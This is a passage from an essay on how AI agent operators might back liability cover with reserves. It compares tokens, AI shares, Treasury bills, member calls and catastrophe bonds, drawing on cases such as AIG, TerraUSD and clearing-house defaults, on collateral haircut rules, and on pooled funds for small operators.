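| AIG, 2008 | Cash, to be posted on demand | Falling mortgage prices and downgrades raised the demands and weakened AIG | Access to cash | Customers, in full, after a government rescue |
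| Bond insurers, 2008 | The insurers' own capital | Mortgage losses hit many guarantees at once | Credit ratings | Banks, in part |
| TerraUSD, 2022 | LUNA and $2.5bn of outside assets | LUNA's value depended on confidence in TerraUSD | Confidence, then LUNA's price | Mostly those who sold early |
| Stream Finance, 2025 | Partly its own token | Stream created the token it borrowed against | The assets behind the token | No compensation found |
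| PG&E, 2020 | Half cash, half its own shares | The fires had lowered the share price | The fund was too small | Victims, 66% by April 2024 |
| Aave, 2026 | Assets matching the loans | Little, but their owners could withdraw | Access, as stakers gave notice | Nobody from this fund by September 2026 |
| USDC, 2023 | Treasury bills and bank deposits | One bank held 8% of the reserves | Access over a weekend | Holders who waited, in full |
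| Ajax Re, 2008 | Securities guaranteed by Lehman | None with earthquakes; mortgages hurt both the securities and Lehman | Lehman's guarantee | Investors, about 28%; no earthquake occurred |
| Mariah Re, 2011 | A Treasury money market fund | None | Nothing | The insurer, in full |

The size of the backing was a poor guide to whether it would pay. LUNA was worth more than all the TerraUSD in existence until the run had started, while Mariah Re held exactly $100 million and paid $100 million. The source of the backing's value mattered more. PG&E's shares recovered because people kept buying electricity, but LUNA had little use once TerraUSD had failed.

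AIG's customers and USDC's holders recovered everything, but the US government had stepped in both times. An agent operator's customers can't count on that.

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often reserves fail, but they give some idea of which delays and falls in collateral value are worth testing.

### Five reserves and a $100 million failure

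Suppose a flaw in a shared model costs many customers a total of $100 million in one week, and nobody disputes the claims. The reserves and assumptions in this comparison are illustrative.

| Reserve before the failure | Milder case | Main case | Harsher case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125m of the operator's own tokens | Fall 20%: pays $100m | Fall 80%: pays $25m | Fall 95%: pays $6m |
| $150m of shares in AI companies | Fall 20%: pays $100m | Fall 40%: pays $90m | Fall 60%: pays $60m |
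| $100m of Treasury bills | Pays $100m | Pays $100m | Pays $100m |
| $40m of bills and $60m callable from members | All members pay: $100m | Half pay: $70m | A fifth pay: $52m |
| $40m of bills and a $60m catastrophe bond | Trigger fires: $100m | Trigger fires: $100m | Trigger doesn't fire: $40m |

To survive the 80% fall, the operator would need $500 million of its own tokens, four times as many as it has.

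The assumed 40% fall in AI shares is only slightly worse than CrowdStrike's, but it is severe for a broad portfolio because no agent failure has yet done so much damage to a whole group of companies.

The reserve with a catastrophe bond ties for first in the main case and drops to fourth in the harsher one. The bond's money is safe in both cases, but if the bond's trigger isn't met, the $60 million goes back to investors.

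One default gives some evidence on how many members pay when called. In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian power trader, couldn't meet a collateral call after the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices widened sharply. According to *Deconstructing default*, published by the futures industry's trade body, FIA, the clearing house lost €114 million. It covered €7 million itself and took €107 million from its members' default fund. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) records that the clearing house sent notices on a Thursday asking members to refill the fund by the following Monday. They did so in full. The average share was only about €640,000 across the market's 166 members, and the loss came from one trader's bet.

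Collateral calls worked less well in Hong Kong in 1987, when the whole market was falling. *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021), from the Reserve Bank of Australia's Bulletin, describes the case of the city's futures exchange. On 19 October share prices fell about 11%, and the exchange collected over 96% of an emergency call for collateral. American shares then fell 22.6%, and members failed to pay nearly 30% of what they owed. The shortfall exceeded the guarantor's entire resources, and the guarantee needed a HK$2 billion bailout to continue.

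If 70% of members had paid in the comparison above, the reserve with callable money would have provided $82 million. Assuming that only half pay is harsher than Hong Kong's experience, but not unreasonable for a pool with few members who all sell or use the same technology. The Hong Kong members also owed the money on their own and their clients' trades, and members may resist more when they have to pay for someone else's mistake.

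### What each reserve costs per year

If the reserve's owner pays 9% a year for money and Treasury bills earn 4%, each $100 million of bills costs $5 million a year to hold. The other assumptions in this cost comparison are that AI shares earn 8% a year on average, the failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the catastrophe bond pays investors a 12% coupon, the middle of the range in the AI Frontiers proposal.

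| Reserve | Yearly cost of keeping it ready | Left unpaid in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| Own tokens | About $0 | $75m |
| AI shares | $1.5m | $10m |
| Treasury bills | $5m | $0 |
| Bills and calls | $2m | $30m |
| Bills and catastrophe bond | $9.2m | $0 |

The bond's cost, unlike the others', includes having investors bear the first $60 million of loss. A fairer comparison adds the average claims the owner would pay under each design, which brings the bills to $7 million a year and the bond design to $10 million. On these numbers, an owner with $100 million to spare should prefer the bills. The bond suits an owner that has $40 million and needs $100 million of cover now.

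Combining bills with calls is harder to dismiss, because it costs $3 million a year less than the all-bills reserve. In exchange, victims would face a $30 million shortfall about once in 50 years, or $600,000 a year on average. The all-bills reserve is therefore worth the extra money only if each unpaid dollar causes about five dollars of further harm, for instance by bankrupting a business that was waiting for the money. If the chance of failure were 10% a year instead of 2%, one dollar of further harm would be enough.

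The five-point gap between the cost of money and the return on bills may also be too large. Part of the return the owner gives up by holding bills is payment for risk it no longer takes. With a two-point gap, the all-bills reserve would cost $2 million a year, and the break-even would drop from five dollars of further harm to two.

The token reserve looks cheapest only because the victims bear most of the loss. An operator that pays little for a failure also has less reason to prevent one, an effect this calculation leaves out.

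### Rules that finance already uses

Banks and clearing houses have had rules against the weakest of these reserves for years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Margin requirements*, agreed with IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, sets the main international rules for derivatives that don't pass through a clearing house. It requires two kinds of collateral. Variation margin covers the change in a contract's value so far, and the parties exchange it regularly, for example daily. Initial margin covers how much further the value might move, if one party defaults, before the other can replace the contract. It must cover 99% of ten-day moves, estimated from data that include a period of financial stress.

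AIG had promised something like variation margin. An agent's customer mostly needs the equivalent of initial margin, because agents can cause losses so quickly.

The rules also require that collateral hold its value in a crisis and not be significantly correlated with the creditworthiness of the party that posts it. A party therefore cannot post securities issued by itself or a related company. This rules out the operator's own tokens, whatever the haircut.

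For acceptable assets, the standard haircuts are 0% for cash, 0.5% for government debt due within a year, up to 8% for good corporate bonds, and 15% for gold and for shares in major indices. With a 15% haircut, the $150 million of AI shares would count as $127.5 million of cover, but after a 40% fall they would pay only $90 million. The standard haircut isn't meant for shares that fall for the same reason the claim arises, so an underwriter should either reject AI shares under the correlation rule or apply a much larger haircut. Private lenders also ask for larger haircuts when the borrower and the collateral are likely to default together, according to *Demystifying Repo Haircuts* (2025), a paper from the bond-market trade body ICMA.

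Clearing houses follow Principle 5 of CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), written by central banks and securities regulators. Australia's version, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties Standard 5*, bars members from posting their own shares or debt, or those of closely linked companies. A clearing house has to value collateral at least daily, base haircuts on stressed markets and have someone independent check its method every year. It generally can't accept bank guarantees.

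Under the Australian standard, clearing houses should also avoid holding so much of one asset that they couldn't sell it quickly without moving the price. They can cap their holdings of an asset or charge members extra above a threshold. Suppose an operator's token trades $2 million a day, and an underwriter thinks it can sell a tenth of that volume each day without moving the price much. Ten days of sales would raise $2 million at the starting price, so the underwriter should count no more than that, before any haircut, even if the operator pledges $50 million of the token.

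Most clearing houses keep a default fund for losses that exceed the members' collateral. *Skin in the Game* (2015), also from the Reserve Bank's Bulletin, describes the usual order in which a clearing house uses its money. The right-hand column adds a possible equivalent for agents.

| Order | Clearing house | Agent reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defaulting member's collateral and fund contribution | The stake of the operator at fault |
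| 2 | Some of the clearing house's own capital | Some of the underwriter's own capital |
| 3 | The other members' paid-in contributions | A shared pool of Treasury bills |
| 4 | Further payments called from members | Calls on other operators, or a catastrophe bond |

A clearing house's fund has to be large enough to cover the default of the member with the largest exposure in extreme but plausible conditions, or of the two largest if the clearing house is important to several countries. An agent underwriter should apply this rule to models rather than customers, because one model's failure can cause losses for many customers at once. If customers with $80 million of cover all use one model, and those with $50 million use another, the fund should be $80 million to withstand one model's failure or $130 million to withstand both. If no customer has more than $5 million of cover, applying the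 rule to the largest customer would give a fund of only $5 million.

### Haircuts that rise in a crisis

A haircut that was adequate in calm markets may look too small once prices start to fall. If underwriters then raise it, operators need more collateral just when their assets are worth less, and they may have to sell some to get it.

Suppose an operator has to provide $85 million of cover and pledges $100 million of AI shares at a 15% haircut. If the shares fall 20% to $80 million, they count as $68 million and the operator has to add $17 million. If the underwriter also raises the haircut to 40%, the shares count as only $48 million and the operator has to add $37 million, $20 million of which comes from the higher haircut.

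If the operator and its competitors all raise cash by selling other AI shares, their sales push prices down again and reduce the value of one another's collateral. A further 10% fall would leave the pledged shares worth $72 million and add another $4.8 million to the demand.

Haircuts rose sharply during the financial crisis. *The role of margin requirements and haircuts in procyclicality* (Committee on the Global Financial System, 2010) reports typical figures from interviews with banks, hedge funds and other firms. Between June 2007 and June 2009, the haircut for the safest borrowers rose from 10% to 100% on AAA-rated structured products, meaning lenders no longer accepted them as collateral. It rose from 10% to 15% on shares from the largest economies, and from 0% to 0.5% on those economies' short-term government bonds.

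*Haircuts* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010) found a similar pattern in data from one large dealer, which had asked for no haircut on any of these assets before the crisis. Haircuts on securities linked to subprime mortgages eventually reached 100%. They also reached 20% on securitised debt with no subprime loans in it, because lenders had become wary of the whole category. The paper put the market for such secured loans at about $10 trillion, so an average haircut of 20% would have forced borrowers to sell assets to raise $2 trillion.

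How much haircuts contributed to the crisis is disputed. ICMA argues that the committee's evidence refutes Gorton and Metrick, since it showed that haircuts were generally stable while lenders cut credit limits and shortened loans. The committee did find that lenders often cut limits first, and most of its interviewees didn't describe haircuts as part of a downward spiral. But it also reported several rounds of increases, particularly for securitised assets. Both accounts fit the figures if the assets are considered separately. Haircuts barely changed on government bonds but changed enormously on complicated mortgage debt, which an operator's token would probably resemble.

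The same process has since happened faster in crypto markets. On one day in October 2025, exchanges closed more than $5 billion of traders' positions, about 17 times the usual amount, according to Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging*. Over $3.5 billion of that was closed within an hour, and the forced sales pushed prices down, which led to more forced sales. An agent reserve held in crypto could lose value on such a day even if no agent had failed.

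The usual remedy is to set haircuts high in good times and leave them there. With a 40% haircut from the start, the operator in the example would have pledged about $142 million of shares. After the 20% fall they would be worth $113 million, still well above the $85 million of cover. But this helps only if the underwriter is willing to let the margin shrink. If it insists on a full 40% haircut every day, it will still demand $17 million after the fall, and the higher haircut will have removed only the extra $20 million. The people the committee interviewed also said that higher haircuts in normal times might not prevent large calls when prices fall.

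An underwriter would also find it hard to keep haircuts high alone. The committee found that competition pushed them down before the crisis, and an operator offered 15% by one underwriter will not choose another that asks for 40%. A common minimum, imposed by regulators or lawfully agreed among insurers, would help, though underwriters could still compete by loosening other terms, such as the policy limit. Treasury bills avoid most of this problem because a haircut of 0.5% leaves little to cut or raise.

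### Choosing the terms of an agent reserve

Once victims' payments depend on Treasury bills, the main choice is how much to pay in beforehand. In the Nasdaq default, money already in the fund paid the €107 million, and the calls to members only refilled it. If some members had refused, the people owed money would still have been paid, although the next default would have been more dangerous. An agent pool could likewise prefund its largest plausible common failure and use calls to rebuild the fund afterwards. In the five-reserve comparison, by contrast, the calls had to pay current victims, so each missing contribution became an unpaid claim.

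Relying on calls is cheap, and American nuclear insurance does so for most of its money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for the private layer at about $1.5 million a year per site. But nuclear companies own power plants that are hard to move or close overnight. AI agent operators have much less to lose by leaving, so a reserve should apply a larger discount to their promises to pay.

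A cap on cover for any one model reduces the loss itself. If an underwriter had limited its customers on the faulty model to $50 million of cover, the reserve with callable money would have paid in full even with half its members missing. The AI shares would also have covered the claims after a 40% fall. The token reserve would still have paid only half the claims. But a cap forces the underwriter to turn customers away or persuade them to use another model.

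Caps also have to follow the source of the risk. In Paris in 1974, one member of a commodities clearing house went from 9% of all open positions to 56% within a year as sugar prices soared, and the clearing house never recovered from that member's default. In Kuala Lumpur in 1984, a clearing house told a member to restrict its trading because one client had built up a large bet against palm oil. The client then spread further trades among five other members, and all six defaulted. Six operators that use the same model would also look diversified in an underwriter's list of customers. Operators can change models in an afternoon, so the underwriter would need to check which model each agent is actually using, perhaps from its logs.

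Victims may need some money long before the full amount is settled. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't use. The NRC reports that families sent back several thousand dollars. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. An agent underwriter could similarly pay, for example, 30% of a documented loss within three days and the rest after an assessor checked the claim. For $100 million in losses, it would need $30 million in cash or in bills it could sell immediately. Some early payments would turn out to be too high, and the underwriter might not get the difference back.

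The money also has to stay available if whoever holds it fails. When Lehman went bankrupt, some hedge funds and asset managers couldn't reclaim collateral they had posted with it. The Basel rules now require a firm that takes initial margin to keep it separate from the firm's own assets and make sure it is immediately available if the other party defaults. They also strictly limit lending or pledging the margin again. An agent underwriter could meet these aims by keeping the bills with an independent custodian.

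### Making full backing affordable for small operators

One objection to a reserve of Treasury bills is that only large companies can afford it. A start-up with $500,000 in the bank can't set aside $1 million per customer contract, so customers who insist on such a reserve will end up buying from Google or Microsoft. With less competition, more customers would depend on the same few agents, which could also worsen failures that affect many customers at once.

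Sharing the reserve in layers reduces the cost considerably. Suppose 100 small operators each need $1 million of cover. If each bought its own bills, they would hold $100 million in total, and each would pay $50,000 a year at the five-point cost used above. Suppose instead that they form a pool in which at most 30 operators may use the same model. Each puts up a stake of $50,000 in bills, which pays first. The pool covers the remaining $950,000 for up to 30 operators at once, so it needs $28.5 million.

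| Arrangement | Total bills | Yearly cost per operator | Share of claims paid if one model fails | If two models fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator alone | $100m | $50,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Pool sized for one model | $33.5m | About $17,000 | 100% | 53% |
| Pool sized for two models | $62m | $31,000 | 100% | 100% |

These costs exclude the claims, which the operators would have to fund under any arrangement. The saving comes from the limit of 30, which assumes that the operators' models won't all fail together. An attack that worked on every leading model would cost $100 million, and the smaller pool could pay only a third of that. The operators could add a catastrophe bond or calls for that case, and tell customers that this layer is less certain to pay.

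The operator's own stake is mainly meant to make it careful. Clearing houses have argued for years over how large their own stake should be. *Skin in the Game* reports that several had contributed only 1% to 6% of their pooled funds. CME, an American clearing house, had put $100 million into its main service, while its members had put in over $3.3 billion. The article argues that the stake should be judged against the clearing house's own capital rather than the size of the fund. By that measure, a flat stake for every operator would be a mistake, because $50,000 is a large sum for a start-up with $500,000 and negligible for Google.

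It also matters who sets the stake. The model in *I've got you under my skin* suggests that clearing houses want to contribute as little as possible, while their members prefer services where the clearing house's contribution plays a larger role. *One for my baby (and one more for the road)* warns that too large a contribution can give members less reason to be careful. It proposes using some of the clearing house's money before its members' contributions and some after them.

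The underwriter or manager of an agent pool needs a stake for the same reason. The Paris clearing house let its largest member keep trading for a week after that member missed its payments. The clearing house could lose no more than its own small equity, and a recovery in sugar prices would have prevented any loss. A pool manager with little money at risk could likewise be tempted to keep covering a model after its agents began making serious errors, hoping the provider would fix it before the claims arrived.

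For operators with almost no cash, the pool could accept a stake in their own tokens and count it as zero when calculating what it can pay. The pool in the example would then have to hold $30 million in bills instead of $28.5 million to survive one model's failure. Each operator would not have to find $50,000, and its share of the yearly cost would fall slightly, to $15,000. Because tokens deter less than cash, the pool could ask new operators to replace their tokens with bills as their revenue grows, and offer only small amounts of cover until then.
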